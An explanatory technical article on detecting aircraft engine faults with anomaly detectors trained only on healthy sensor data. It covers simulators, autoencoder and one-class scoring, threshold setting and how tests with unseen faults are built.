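# Machine-learning fault detection in aircraft engines when the faults were not in the training data

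## Aircraft engines, their faults and the shortage of fault data

Machine-learning fault detection in aircraft engines uses statistical models, trained on sensor records, to detect when part of an engine has begun to work badly. Serious faults are rare, so engineers have few examples to train on. They therefore train many of these models only on healthy data, meaning records from engines believed to have no fault. Such models, called anomaly detectors, learn how a healthy engine behaves and flag readings that depart from that behaviour. In principle, they can catch a fault that nobody has recorded before. How well this works depends on how a fault changes the engine's readings and on what else changes the same readings.

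### The path of the air

Most airliners use turbofan engines. The fan at the front pushes most of the air through a bypass duct around the engine's core, and this air supplies most of the thrust. The rest enters the low-pressure compressor and then the high-pressure compressor, which does most of the compression. Fuel burns in the compressed air in the burner, and the hot gas drives the high-pressure turbine and then the low-pressure turbine before leaving through a nozzle. The high-pressure turbine turns the high-pressure compressor through the core shaft, and the low-pressure turbine turns the fan and the low-pressure compressor through the fan shaft.

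Much of the research uses a simulated engine of this layout, NASA's C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation). In *A Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation of a Large Commercial Aircraft Engine*, DeCastro, Litt and Frederick (2008) gave the simulator's control logic eight sensors, which they consider typical of commercial turbofans in type and number. In *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation*, Arias Chao, Goebel and colleagues (2019) used a larger set from the same simulator, with fourteen engine signals plus altitude, Mach number and throttle angle.

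| Place in the engine | Signals in the 2019 research data | Sensors of the C-MAPSS control logic |
|---|---|---|
| Fan inlet | temperature | temperature, pressure |
| Fan outlet and bypass duct | one pressure each | none |
| Low-pressure compressor outlet | temperature, pressure | temperature |
| High-pressure compressor outlet | temperature, static pressure | static pressure |
| Burner | fuel flow, outlet pressure | none |
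| High-pressure turbine outlet | temperature | temperature |
| Low-pressure turbine outlet | temperature, pressure | pressure |
| Shafts | fan speed, core speed | fan speed, core speed |

Altitude, Mach number, throttle angle and fan-inlet temperature describe the operating conditions, which drive all the other readings. Faults are easier for a detector to find with the longer list of signals than with the shorter one.

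### Efficiency and flow capacity

Dirt, erosion, corrosion and swallowed objects all damage the blades that the air flows over. Engineers sum up the result for each component in two health parameters. Efficiency compares the component with a perfect one. For a compressor it is the temperature rise that a lossless machine would need to reach a given pressure, divided by the rise that really occurs:

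$$\eta = \frac{T_{\text{out, ideal}} - T_{\text{in}}}{T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}}}$$

For a turbine, efficiency is instead the work the gas actually delivers divided by the work it could ideally deliver. Flow capacity is the mass of air or gas that a component passes at a given shaft speed and pressure ratio, corrected to standard inlet temperature and pressure. Five rotating components with two parameters each give ten parameters. Fault magnitude is usually the percentage loss in one of them.

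DeCastro and colleagues list a pressure ratio of 21.8 and an efficiency of 0.8615 for the high-pressure compressor at its design point. These figures can be used to estimate the effect of a 1% loss in efficiency. If air enters at 300 K and behaves as an ideal gas with a heat-capacity ratio of 1.4, lossless compression would heat it by 424 K. At an efficiency of 0.8615, the rise is 424/0.8615, or 492 K, so the air leaves at 792 K. If the efficiency falls by 1%, the rise becomes 497 K, which makes the outlet air 5 K hotter, and the compressor needs about 1% more power to deliver the same pressure.

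The high-pressure turbine must supply that power, which leaves less energy in the gas for the low-pressure turbine to drive the fan. The engine's controller adds fuel to keep the fan at the speed set by the throttle. Fuel flow and turbine temperatures rise, the core shaft settles at a slightly different speed, and thrust hardly changes. Damage to one component therefore changes several readings, some of them far downstream of it.

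These changes are all small compared with the effect of the weather. In a healthy compressor at the same pressure ratio, inlet air that is 2 K warmer also raises the outlet temperature by about 5 K. A reading of 797 K is therefore not evidence of a fault until someone has allowed for the operating conditions.

Identifying the damaged part from sensor readings is harder still. *A Machine Learning Framework for Turbofan Health Estimation via Inverse Problem Formulation* (Leyli-Abadi, Thil and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with the engine maker Safran, points out that several different states of health can produce nearly identical sensor values. Its simulated engine has ten health parameters and seven sensors. Some damage may not affect the health parameters. A crack can grow in a turbine disc without much effect on efficiency or flow, and a detector that uses only temperatures, pressures,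 speeds and fuel flow has little chance of finding it.

### Monitoring in service

Rabenoro, Lacaille and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Aircraft Engine Diagnostic via Expert Indicator Aggregation*, describe how engines are monitored at Snecma, the French manufacturer now part of Safran. The aircraft sends messages to the ground by satellite, with an overview of the engine's state and measurements from chosen moments such as engine start. Algorithms designed by experts check these messages over successive flights for early signs of degradation: a jump in the average of a reading, a change in its scatter, or a new slope. If a human operator confirms an anomaly that the algorithms flag, the airline receives a maintenance recommendation, which may mean an unscheduled inspection.

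A flight may yield only one snapshot per engine. Bellas, Bouveyron and colleagues (2015), in *Anomaly detection based on confidence intervals using SOM*, used 2,472 cruise snapshots from 16 engines, typically two per flight, one each for the left and right engines. They sorted the snapshots into five groups of similar flight conditions and fitted linear models that predict each reading from those conditions and the engine's identity and age. They kept the residual, which is the measured value minus the predicted one. In one example, an artificial fault in the fuel flow is not visible in the raw readings but is clearly visible in the residuals.

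At one reading per second, a continuous record of a two-hour flight has 7,200 rows, compared with one for a snapshot. It includes the climb and descent, when the readings change fastest. Pratt & Whitney, the American engine maker, bases maintenance recommendations on data from takeoff to landing, according to AIN's *Pratt & Whitney, Collins Collaborate on Full-flight Data Collection* (2022).

Engine control is a separate job. The controller adjusts the fuel many times a second (67 times in C-MAPSS) and keeps speeds, pressures and temperatures inside fixed limits. Cockpit warnings also use limits. They alert the crew when a reading such as exhaust temperature or oil pressure crosses a limit, and the crew may have to act at once. The compressor in the example above crosses no limit. Trend monitoring on the ground is meant to find faults like this, which can take several flights. Most anomaly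 detectors in the research literature would be part of trend monitoring, as one more algorithm whose flags a person reviews.

### Why labelled faults are scarce

Aircraft engines are extremely reliable. For the CFM56-7B, an engine used on the Boeing 737, Rabenoro and colleagues report a 2013 rate of 0.002 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine flight hours, or one per 500,000 hours. At that rate, an engine that flies 3,000 hours a year would average more than 160 years between shutdowns.

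Even very large fleets provide limited fault data. RTX, Pratt & Whitney's parent company, reports 50 million hours of flight data from the GTF engine family in *Moving faster by working smarter* (2026). At the shutdown rate of the CFM56-7B, a different engine, that many hours would include about 100 shutdowns from all causes. The data are also proprietary, so outside researchers cannot freely train on them.

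Milder faults are more common than shutdowns, but someone has to find and label them. Rabenoro and colleagues note that scheduled maintenance tends to remove early damage before it becomes obvious, and experts would need a great deal of time to find its traces in old records. Researchers can't create their own examples either, because nobody will deliberately damage an airliner's engine. Bellas and colleagues instead added the signatures of 12 known defects, supplied by Snecma's experts, to real readings. Confidentiality required them to publish the defects under numbers instead of names.

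The real faults in a research dataset can all be of the same type. *Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions* (2019) used data from a fleet of 112 gas turbines. Twelve had known faults, all in the stator vanes. The other 100 were treated as healthy because experts had found nothing wrong with them, though some may have had faults that the experts missed.

### Faults that were on nobody's list

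Suppose an airline did collect enough cases to train an ordinary classifier with three classes: healthy, damaged high-pressure compressor, and damaged high-pressure turbine. The classifier outputs three probabilities that add up to one. If the low-pressure turbine then develops a fault, the classifier can only name the wrong part or, worse, return "healthy". *Deep Variational Autoencoder Classifier for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis* describes this tendency of trained classifiers to assign new faults to known classes. Rejecting answers whose highest probability is low is an unreliable fix, because neural networks can give a very high probability to one class even when the input is unlike anything in their training data.

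*Implicit supervision for fault detection and segmentation of emerging fault types* (Arias Chao, Adey and Fink, 2019) treats this as an open-set problem, in which kinds of fault unknown when the model was built may appear. Here, engineers have confirmed that an engine was healthy up to some past inspection. The records after that date are unlabelled and may contain faults of unknown number and kind. The model has to flag all of these, along with any new kinds, absent from those records, that appear once it is in use.

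The argument for training a model only on healthy data is that healthy readings resemble one another while faults may not, a difference the same paper brings out. A model can learn what healthy readings have in common, but ten examples of compressor damage may not help it detect turbine damage. The drawback of training only on healthy data is that an alarm means only that a reading is unlike that data. It does not identify the damaged part, and the engine may not be damaged.

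### New faults and new healthy conditions

A difference between the statistics of the data a model was trained on and those of the data it meets later is a distribution shift. Two quite different events can cause one here. Write $w$ for the operating conditions and $x$ for the sensor readings. The probability of seeing a particular combination splits into two factors:

$$p(x, w) = p(w)\,p(x \mid w)$$

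The first factor, $p(w)$, describes where and how the aircraft flies, and the second, $p(x \mid w)$, describes how the engine responds. When an airline moves an aircraft to a hotter airport or to shorter routes, $p(w)$ changes but $p(x \mid w)$ stays the same. A fault changes $p(x \mid w)$, so the engine gives different readings at the same altitude, speed, throttle and inlet temperature.

In theory, the effects of a fault are easy to separate from those of changing operating conditions. But a detector has only a finite sample of healthy flights, and in conditions the sample doesn't cover, it has to estimate how a healthy engine would respond. A poor estimate can cause a false alarm. The detector can also miss a fault. Arias Chao, Goebel and colleagues warn that when samples are limited and come from widely varying conditions, the variation can mask the signs of a fault. They report that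 such detectors are generally very accurate when the healthy training data clearly represent the conditions under test.

That proviso can fail in ordinary operation. *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset Under Real Flight Conditions* (Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes nine simulated engines, six for training and three for testing. Two of the test engines fly shorter and lower routes than any of the training engines, so the training flights do not fully represent theirs. The split into two factors is also slightly oversimplified, because the healthy response varies between engines. Each simulated engine starts life with a slightly different degree of wear, so two healthy engines can give different readings in identical conditions.

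### The two simulators

Even when a detector is trained without fault data, researchers need such data to measure how many faults it would miss. This is the main reason the research depends on simulators.

DeCastro and colleagues built C-MAPSS because researchers had no realistic commercial-engine simulation free of proprietary data. It simulates a large two-shaft turbofan with 90,000 pounds of thrust. Each rotating component is represented by a table, or map, that relates pressure ratio, flow and efficiency to shaft speed, and a solver finds the state in which the flows through all the components match. To create a fault, the user changes a health parameter, and the simulator calculates the new readings, with the controller reacting as it would in flight. The user knows exactly which part is damaged, by how much and since when, which is more than anyone usually knows about a real engine.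 The model omits some effects, including three-dimensional flow, the slow transfer of heat into metal, and changes in the gap between blade tips and casing.

The AGTF30 (Advanced Geared Turbofan 30,000) is a later NASA model of a smaller engine with 30,000 pounds of thrust. *Control Design for an Advanced Geared Turbofan Engine* (Chapman and Litt, 2017) describes the engine as a concept for a future airliner. A gearbox lets the fan turn at about a third of the speed of the low-pressure shaft, the fan nozzle can change its area, and more than 20 times as much air goes around the core as through it. There are no measurements from an AGTF30 in service to check the model against. The model is open source, whereas NASA's catalogue page *C-MAPSS Aircraft Engine Simulator Data*, updated in August 2025, lists C-MAPSS as unavailable for download during a review.

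Papers that use these models often emphasize "real flight conditions", meaning that the altitude, speed and throttle inputs come from a commercial jet's recorder. The engine's response and the faults are both simulated.

Recent work still depends on simulated engines. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders (2026)* uses C-MAPSS data. Its detector trains on the first 85% of an engine's life, which serves as the healthy baseline, and is tested on the final 10%. Leyli-Abadi and colleagues criticise the original C-MAPSS data for an unrealistic pattern of wear, and the newer C-MAPSS data for engines that wear out fast and never receive maintenance. They provide more than 500 simulated engine histories in which components wear at varying speeds and repairs partly reverse the wear.

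## How a detector trained on healthy data scores a reading and raises an alarm

An anomaly detector uses a model trained on healthy data to reduce each set of readings to a number, the anomaly score, and raises an alarm when the score is higher than a healthy engine should produce. Its designers must decide how to combine the evidence from different sensors, where to set the threshold, and how long a high score must last before it triggers an alarm. Because of these choices, two detectors with the same neural network can give very different numbers of false alarms.

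In the earlier example, the compressor has lost 1% of its efficiency and its outlet is at 797 K instead of 792 K, so the detector has to pick out a difference of 5 K.

The software first puts all signals on a common scale, because altitude runs to tens of thousands of feet while the Mach number stays below 1. Hsu, Frusque and Fink (2023), in *A Comparison of Residual-based Methods on Fault Detection*, subtract each signal's training mean from the reading and divide by the signal's training standard deviation. A value of 2 then means two standard deviations above the training average, whether the signal is a pressure or a shaft speed.

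### Predicting the readings

An operating-condition model predicts the sensor readings from the operating conditions alone. With $w$ and $x$ as before and $M$ for the trained model, the residual is

$$r^{\text{OC}} = x - M(w)$$

Hsu and colleagues used a neural network with two layers of 128 neurons as $M$. It predicts 14 sensor readings from the four operating conditions and is trained to minimize the squared residuals on healthy flights. A physics-based simulation of the engine can also serve as $M$. For the worn compressor, a good model predicts 792 K and leaves a residual of 5 K.

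The model predicts a healthy engine's readings from the operating conditions alone. Anything else that changes the readings appears in the residual, including ordinary wear and small differences between new engines. Hsu and colleagues train one model on the first 16 flights of all 30 of their simulated engines, so it predicts the readings of a typical engine. An engine that has run 2 K hotter than the others since delivery will have a residual of about 2 K throughout its life.

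### Rebuilding the readings

An autoencoder takes in the operating conditions and the sensor readings together, $z = (w, x)$. Its first half, the encoder $E$, compresses them into a short code, and its second half, the decoder $D$, tries to rebuild them from that code. The residual is the part it fails to rebuild:

$$r^{\text{AE}} = z - D(E(z))$$

The autoencoder in the same comparison compresses 18 signals into eight numbers. This works for a healthy engine because its signals are closely related. For example, fuel flow, shaft speeds and turbine temperatures all rise together when the throttle opens. The autoencoder learns these relations from healthy data, and eight numbers are too few to also describe signals that don't follow them.

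An autoencoder trained on healthy data detects faults if healthy readings follow a few strong patterns and the faults break them. It misses a fault that moves the readings along a healthy pattern, because it reconstructs those readings well and the residual stays small.

To illustrate the problem, suppose an autoencoder takes only the temperatures at the compressor's inlet and outlet and compresses them into one number. In a healthy engine, inlet air that is 2 K warmer makes the outlet about 5 K hotter, so the healthy readings lie on a line. The worn compressor's reading, 300 K and 797 K, is off that line, and the autoencoder can at best return the nearest point on it. On a scale where 2 K at the inlet counts as much as 5 K at the outlet, that point is 301 K and 794.5 K. The residuals are −1 K at the inlet and +2.5 K at the outlet. The outlet residual is only half of the 5 K excess, and the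 inlet thermometer, which is working perfectly, could be mistaken for faulty because it has a residual too.

Giving the autoencoder more signals helps, because the other signals then determine the operating conditions more precisely. But the faulty reading is always one of the inputs, and it shifts the reconstruction towards the faulty value. An operating-condition model avoids this problem because it doesn't use the sensor readings to make its prediction. However, the autoencoder's inputs carry some information about how each engine differs from the others, so it can learn to reconstruct the readings of an engine that has always run slightly hot.

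### The variational autoencoder

A variational autoencoder adds randomness and a penalty to this design. For each number $c_j$ in the code, the encoder gives a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The software then draws the code at random,

$$c_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the decoder rebuilds the readings from $c$. Training minimises the average over the random draws of

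$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - D(c) \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the code is from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when every $\mu_j$ is 0 and every $\sigma_j$ is 1. Moving one mean to 2 adds 2 to the divergence, and shrinking one standard deviation to 0.1, which would make the code nearly exact, adds 1.8. Minimising the whole loss maximises a lower bound on the probability the model assigns to the healthy data.

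The penalty packs the codes of healthy readings into one cloud around zero, with few gaps. A code that lies between those of two healthy readings should then decode into a reading that an engine could plausibly produce. Using the penalty adds the assumption that one bell-shaped cloud reasonably describes all healthy operation, but readings from climb, cruise and descent may not fit well into a single cloud.

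Randomness helps in training, but an alarm system should always give the same reading the same score. In their 2019 experiments with a failing compressor, Arias Chao and colleagues therefore use the mean $\mu$ as the code after training. The variational autoencoder is also the basis of KIL-AdaVAE, Arias Chao and colleagues' semi-supervised model for emerging fault types.

### Scoring without residuals

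A one-class network produces a score directly. Michau and Fink (2019), in *Feature Learning for Fault Detection in High-Dimensional Condition-Monitoring Signals*, give every healthy training example the target value 1 and train a network $G$ to output it. The score of a new reading is the distance from that target:

$$s = \lvert 1 - G(c) \rvert$$

The one-class network's input $c$ is the code from an autoencoder, which is a compressed version of the readings. Arias Chao and colleagues use the same score, with an eight-number code and hidden layers of 20 and 100 neurons.

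There is an obvious catch. A network can get every training example right by ignoring its input and always answering 1, and such a network would never raise an alarm. The design of Michau and Fink makes this harder. They give the hidden layer random weights that never change, and calculate only the output weights $v$, with a formula known as ridge regression:

$$v = (C I + H^\top H)^{-1} H^\top \mathbf{1}$$

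Each row of $H$ is the hidden layer's response to one healthy example, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the constant $C$ keeps the weights small. The output has no constant term, so the network has to combine many random functions of the input to add up to 1 on healthy data, and nothing makes the sum stay at 1 for other inputs.

The version by Arias Chao and colleagues trains all its weights and has a constant term, so it could match its training target perfectly by always outputting 1. Training starts from random weights, and the detector can detect faults only to the extent that its output still depends on the input afterward. Both versions assume that a faulty reading will move the output away from 1, which healthy data can't confirm.

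The classical baseline for all these networks is the one-class support vector machine. It stores some of the healthy training readings $z_i$, each with a positive weight $\alpha_i$, and measures how close a new reading is to them:

$$f(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i \exp\left(-\kappa \lVert z - z_i \rVert^2\right) - \rho$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance, and training determines the offset $\rho$. Readings with a negative $f$ count as abnormal. The user also sets $\nu$, an upper limit on the fraction of training readings that can count as abnormal. Arias Chao and colleagues set $\nu$ to 0.001.

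Michau and Fink point out that the usual reading of $f$ assumes that the data follow the distribution implied by the similarity function, usually a Gaussian one, and that the user has specified the number of outliers correctly. Detection improved when they replaced the natural boundary at zero with a threshold set from separate healthy data.

The method also depends on distances between complete sets of readings, which become less informative as the data become more complicated. Michau and Fink simulated 200 sensors that together measured either five or ten underlying physical quantities, and made one of those quantities 20% too large. The support vector machine classified 86% of cases correctly with five quantities and 60% with ten. The accuracy of their own network, an autoencoder followed by a one-class network, fell from 96% to 75%.

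Arias Chao and colleagues chose the baseline's settings by what worked best on the test data, an advantage they gave no other model. A one-class network fed by a plain autoencoder still beat the baseline on all three sets of inputs. But a random-weight network of the kind Michau and Fink favour did worse than the baseline on two of the three, so neural networks don't always improve on it.

### Adding up the sensors or testing each one

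A residual is a list of numbers, one for each signal. The most common way to make a single score out of it is to add up the squares and take the root:

$$h = \sqrt{r_1^2 + r_2^2 + \dots + r_n^2}$$

Alternatively, the detector can give each sensor its own threshold for $|r_i|$ and raise the alarm if any value exceeds its threshold.

Whether a combined score or single-sensor scores work better depends on how widely a fault spreads through the engine. If 14 healthy residuals are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each score's threshold is set three of that score's standard deviations above its healthy average, the threshold is about 5.8 for the combined score and 2.6 for a single sensor.

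| Fault | Shift needed with the combined score | Shift needed with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| affects one sensor | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| affects all 14 sensors equally | 1.2 each | 2.6 each |

The combined score hides a fault that shows up in only one sensor, because it also includes the noise from the 13 unaffected sensors. It is more useful when a fault shifts every sensor's reading slightly, because it adds up changes that would be too small to indicate a fault in any single sensor.

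Hsu and colleagues tried both methods on simulated faults in the fan, the high-pressure compressor and the low-pressure turbine. With the operating-condition model, separate thresholds raised the alarm an average of 15.5 flights after the fault began, compared with 24.2 for the combined score, which missed one fan fault. This suggests that the faults showed up in some sensors well before others. Separate thresholds also give more chances for a false alarm, and they produced one on one engine in 30, while the combined score produced none. That is weak evidence about false alarms, because the test included few healthy flights in which one could occur. On the engine whose scores the paper plots, the first 16 flights were training data and the fault began at flight 24.

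Neither method takes account of the fact that healthy residuals tend to move together. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance*, do this with the Mahalanobis distance. They trained an autoencoder on about 355,000 healthy readings of seven signals from helicopter engines, calculated the covariance matrix $S$ of its residuals, and scored new readings with

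$$d = \sqrt{r^\top S^{-1} r}$$

Suppose the residuals of two turbine temperatures each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so that when one is high the other usually is too. Residuals of +2 and +2 give a combined score of 2.8, and so do residuals of +2 and −2. Separate thresholds at 2.6 would ignore both pairs. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation, so it is 2.1 for the first pair and 8.9 for the second, which a healthy engine almost never produces. On the helicopter data, Sánchez and colleagues report that this distance caught slightly more anomalies than plain squared error for a given share of false ones.

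### Seven exceedances in a healthy flight

Healthy scores vary, so some healthy readings will exceed a threshold low enough to catch small faults. Suppose the designers set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, the value that only 0.1% of healthy scores exceed. A two-hour flight sampled once a second has 7,200 readings, so about seven would exceed the threshold even if the engine were healthy. If these exceedances fell at random and the detector raised an alarm at each one, fewer than one healthy flight in a thousand would finish without a false alarm.

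Real exceedances cluster together. A model that predicts badly during a steep climb does so for minutes at a time, so some flights have dozens of exceedances and others have none. Slightly fewer healthy flights would therefore set off an alarm than if exceedances were random, but there would still be far too many.

### A safety margin

One remedy is to multiply the percentile by a safety margin. Michau and Fink introduced this for the one-class network, and Arias Chao and colleagues use it with a percentile of 99.9 and a margin of 1.5:

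$$\tau = 1.5 \times P_{99.9}\left(\lvert 1 - G \rvert\right)$$

The percentile comes from a validation set of healthy readings that the network hasn't trained on. A network fits its training data better than new data, so a threshold based on training errors would be too low and cause false alarms.

The benefit of the margin depends on how large the rare errors get. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a margin of 1.5 reduces the exceedances from seven per flight to one in about 170 flights. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which large errors are more common, about one healthy flight in five still has an exceedance. Designers seldom know which distribution fits better, because the answer depends on the few most extreme errors in their data.

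The validation set in the compressor experiments was also very small, with roughly 190 readings (6% of about 3,200 healthy ones). The 99.9th percentile of 190 numbers is effectively the largest of them. A new healthy reading has about a 1 in 190 chance of exceeding that maximum. That is five times the intended rate and would mean about 38 exceedances in a two-hour flight. The margin has to compensate for the small validation set as well as for the length of the flight.

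A larger margin makes the detector miss more faults. With a margin of 1.5, a fault has to score 50% higher to be detected than it would with no margin. Michau and Fink measure how far detections exceed the threshold by dividing their scores by it. They tested several detectors on records from a power-plant generator that developed a short circuit. The support vector machine flagged 73.6% of the readings taken after the fault began, with no false alarms, but the flagged readings exceeded the threshold by only 4% on average. Raising its margin from 1.1 to 1.2 would raise the threshold by 9%, and the average detection would fall below it. Their own network flagged 89.1% of the readings, and its detections averaged 20 times the threshold, so it could probably have used a much larger margin.

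### Averaging and waiting

Hsu and colleagues place the threshold for each sensor three standard deviations above the mean healthy score:

$$\tau_i = \mu_i + 3\sigma_i$$

For single readings this would be the more lenient rule. If the residuals are normally distributed, about 0.9% of healthy readings exceed the threshold, or about 66 in a two-hour flight. But the detector averages each sensor's score over the flight and compares the average with the threshold. Averaging over hundreds of readings largely removes brief errors. Errors that last for most of a flight remain, and these can come from a fault, a badly calibrated sensor or conditions that the training data didn't cover. The detector raises the alarm only if the average for at least one sensor stays above its threshold for three consecutive flights.

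Waiting for three consecutive flights above the threshold before raising an alarm filters out random errors very well, but is much less effective against lasting changes in how the aircraft flies. Suppose that 1% of healthy flights have an average above the threshold, and that a fleet's engines make 100,000 flights a year between them. If each high average triggered an alarm, the fleet would have 1,000 false alarms a year. If the flights were independent, three in a row would exceed the threshold only about once in ten years. But they are not independent, because an aircraft that flies an unusual route today will probably fly it again tomorrow. If a high average on one flight makes a high average on the next 50% likely, the fleet still has about 125 false alarms a year. A threshold that adapts to the conditions is one way to deal with these lasting changes.

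Waiting also delays the alarm until at least the third flight on which the fault is visible. This hardly matters for wear that develops over dozens of flights, but it is too late for a damaged blade that will break on the next one. Averaging readings over a whole flight can also hide a fault that shows only during a few minutes of climb. Hsu and colleagues discard climb and descent and use only the readings taken above 85% of the flight's maximum altitude.

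*Unsupervised Fault Detection in Varying Operating Conditions*, by contrast, counts a fault in a gas turbine as detected if the score exceeds the threshold even once, because many of its records contain very few readings after the experts noticed the fault. The turbines produce a reading every five minutes. If 0.1% of healthy readings exceeded the threshold, a healthy month would contain about nine exceedances, so a single one in a longer record would be weak evidence that the detector had found the fault.

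### What the detectors of 2025 and 2026 change

Recent detectors keep the same sequence of steps and alter some of them. Sanami and Aghdam (2025), in *Aero-engines Anomaly Detection using an Unsupervised Fisher Autoencoder*, change how the autoencoder trains. Their model is a variational autoencoder that uses the Fisher divergence in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

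$$D_F(p \,\Vert\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_p\left[\lVert \nabla \log p - \nabla \log q \rVert^2\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the logarithms of the two probabilities, while the Fisher divergence compares the slopes of those logarithms. Sanami and Aghdam argue that comparing slopes makes training less sensitive to outliers and to sparse regions of the data. They also replace the single cloud of healthy codes with a mixture of three, whose positions and widths adjust during training. Idling, take-off and cruise could then each have its own cloud, which would relax the variational autoencoder's most doubtful assumption, that all healthy codes form one cloud.

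The score is still the squared reconstruction error, and the threshold is the 90th percentile of the errors. Such a threshold flags a tenth of the readings used to set it, however good the model is. The evidence that the new loss reduces false alarms comes from plots of the two autoencoders' errors on simulated compressor faults. The plots show a difference but don't measure a false-alarm rate.

*Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders*, from the same team as the helicopter study, changes the autoencoder's input to a sequence of ten flights. An operating-condition model first removes the effects of altitude, speed and throttle where these vary. The autoencoder then rebuilds what is left using long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of neural network that reads a sequence step by step and carries information forward from earlier steps. The score is the mean squared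 error over all sensors and all ten flights. A slow drift that is invisible in any one flight can show up over ten, but a new fault at first affects only one of the ten flights, which dilutes its effect on the score.

The threshold is the mean plus 2.5 standard deviations of the detector's errors on the training data. If scores were normally distributed, 0.6% of healthy windows would exceed it, but 3.4% did on the simplest of the four simulated datasets. Some of the excess may be real wear, because the test labels every window before the last 10% of an engine's life as healthy. Setting the threshold from training errors may also have made it too low, as Michau and Fink warn.

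To filter out brief glitches, the paper proposes waiting until five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. But if the ten-flight window moves forward one flight at a time, neighbouring windows share nine flights, and a flight with a bad sensor reading appears in ten consecutive windows. A single large enough glitch can therefore raise an alarm. The three-flight wait used by Hsu and colleagues avoids this problem because each average comes from a different flight.

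*RAVEN* (Almesafri, Ragab and colleagues, 2026) combines the same two models and tests them on a real engine, a small turbojet on a test bench. An LSTM network predicts six signals (temperatures, pressures and vibration) from the remaining sensors, and an LSTM autoencoder rebuilds the residuals in windows of 40 seconds. Each signal has its own threshold, the 99th percentile of the errors on healthy validation data. About 1% of healthy readings would therefore exceed the threshold, and at 25 readings a second that is about 900 per signal in a one-hour run. RAVEN's main addition is software that groups neighbouring readings above the threshold into events and records how long each event lasts and how large the errors are, so that engineers can discard the short, mild ones.

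In three test runs with excessive vibration at low speed, RAVEN found every event except one and raised no false alarms. A plain autoencoder with a 99th-percentile threshold found a third of the events on average. The sample is tiny (one run had only two events), but the comparison favours removing the effects of operating conditions first.

RAVEN's choice of inputs is riskier than that of Hsu and colleagues. Its predictor also takes in rotor speed and thrust, which an engine fault can change, unlike the altitude or the inlet temperature. In one run, air bubbles in the oil pump kept the engine from reaching full speed. A predictor that treats the low speed as an operating condition will predict readings to match it, so the residual won't show the clearest symptom of the fault. Almesafri and colleagues could still see this fault in the nozzle pressure and the vibration.

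| Detector | What the autoencoder rebuilds | Threshold | Filter before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher autoencoder (2025) | sensor readings and operating settings | 90th percentile | none |
| Helicopter autoencoder (2026) | seven signals, one reading at a time | 85th percentile of the Mahalanobis distance | none |
| LSTM autoencoder (2026) | readings with the effects of operating conditions removed, over ten flights | mean plus 2.5 standard deviations | five consecutive windows, proposed |
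| RAVEN (2026) | residuals of six signals, over 40 seconds | 99th percentile for each signal | grouping into events by length and size |

The two detectors without a filter could not go into service as they are. On a two-hour flight sampled once a second, a healthy engine would exceed a threshold at the 90th percentile 720 times, and one at the 85th percentile 1,080 times. This problem is not visible in the helicopter data, because about 40% of the readings are anomalous and the test scores each reading separately. An airline would have to add a margin to either detector's threshold or a delay before its alarm, and then measure again how many faults it catches.

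## How tests with unseen faults are built and scored

Researchers test an anomaly detector by running it on healthy records it has not trained on and counting the false alarms, then running it on faulty records and counting the faults it misses. Whether a fault is unseen depends on the detector's training data as well as on the test. For a detector trained only on healthy data, every fault is unseen. Some detectors also train on unlabelled records, and any faults in those records are only partly unseen.

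### Seventeen faults in a simulated engine

For their study of emerging fault types, Arias Chao and colleagues simulated 17 faults in the AGTF30. The data contain 13 signals, sampled once a second: altitude, speed, throttle, ambient pressure, fuel flow, both shaft speeds, fan nozzle area, four pressures along the engine, and only one gas temperature, at the high-pressure turbine outlet. Because the compressor outlet temperature isn't measured, a detector has to detect a worn compressor from its effects on fuel flow, core speed and turbine temperature, rather than from the 5 K rise in the earlier example.

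The labelled healthy data cover 10,000 seconds of cruise. An unlabelled set contains another 500 seconds of healthy data and eight faults, and a test set contains the other nine faults. Each fault lasts about 200 seconds and lowers a single health parameter by 1%, 1.5% or 2%.

The faults occur in three segments of the flight. In S1, the aircraft is at 28,000 feet. S2 covers 29,600 to 31,000 feet, with the throttle between 67% and 80%. S3 covers 30,000 to 31,000 feet, with the throttle almost constant at 79%.

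| Health parameter | Faults in the unlabelled set | Fault in the test set | What is new about the test fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan efficiency | 1.0% (S1) | 1.5% (S1) | larger |
| Fan flow capacity | none | 1.0% (S1) | health parameter |
| Low-pressure compressor efficiency | none | 1.5% (S1) | health parameter |
| Low-pressure compressor flow capacity | 2.0% (S1) | 1.5% (S1) | smaller |
| High-pressure compressor efficiency | 1.0% (S2), 2.0% (S1) | 1.5% (S3) | size in between |
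| High-pressure compressor flow capacity | 2.0% (S2) | 1.0% (S1) | smaller |
| High-pressure turbine efficiency | 1.0% (S1), 2.0% (S1) | 1.5% (S3) | size in between |
| High-pressure turbine flow capacity | 2.0% (S1) | 1.5% (S3) | smaller |
| Low-pressure turbine flow capacity | none | 1.0% (S2) | component |

The low-pressure turbine is the only component with a fault in the test set but none in the unlabelled set. Arias Chao and colleagues also list the faults in fan flow capacity and low-pressure compressor efficiency as affecting new components, but the unlabelled set already has a fault in each component, so only the health parameter is new. The other six test faults differ from unlabelled ones only in magnitude: one is larger, three are smaller, and two lie between sizes in the unlabelled set.

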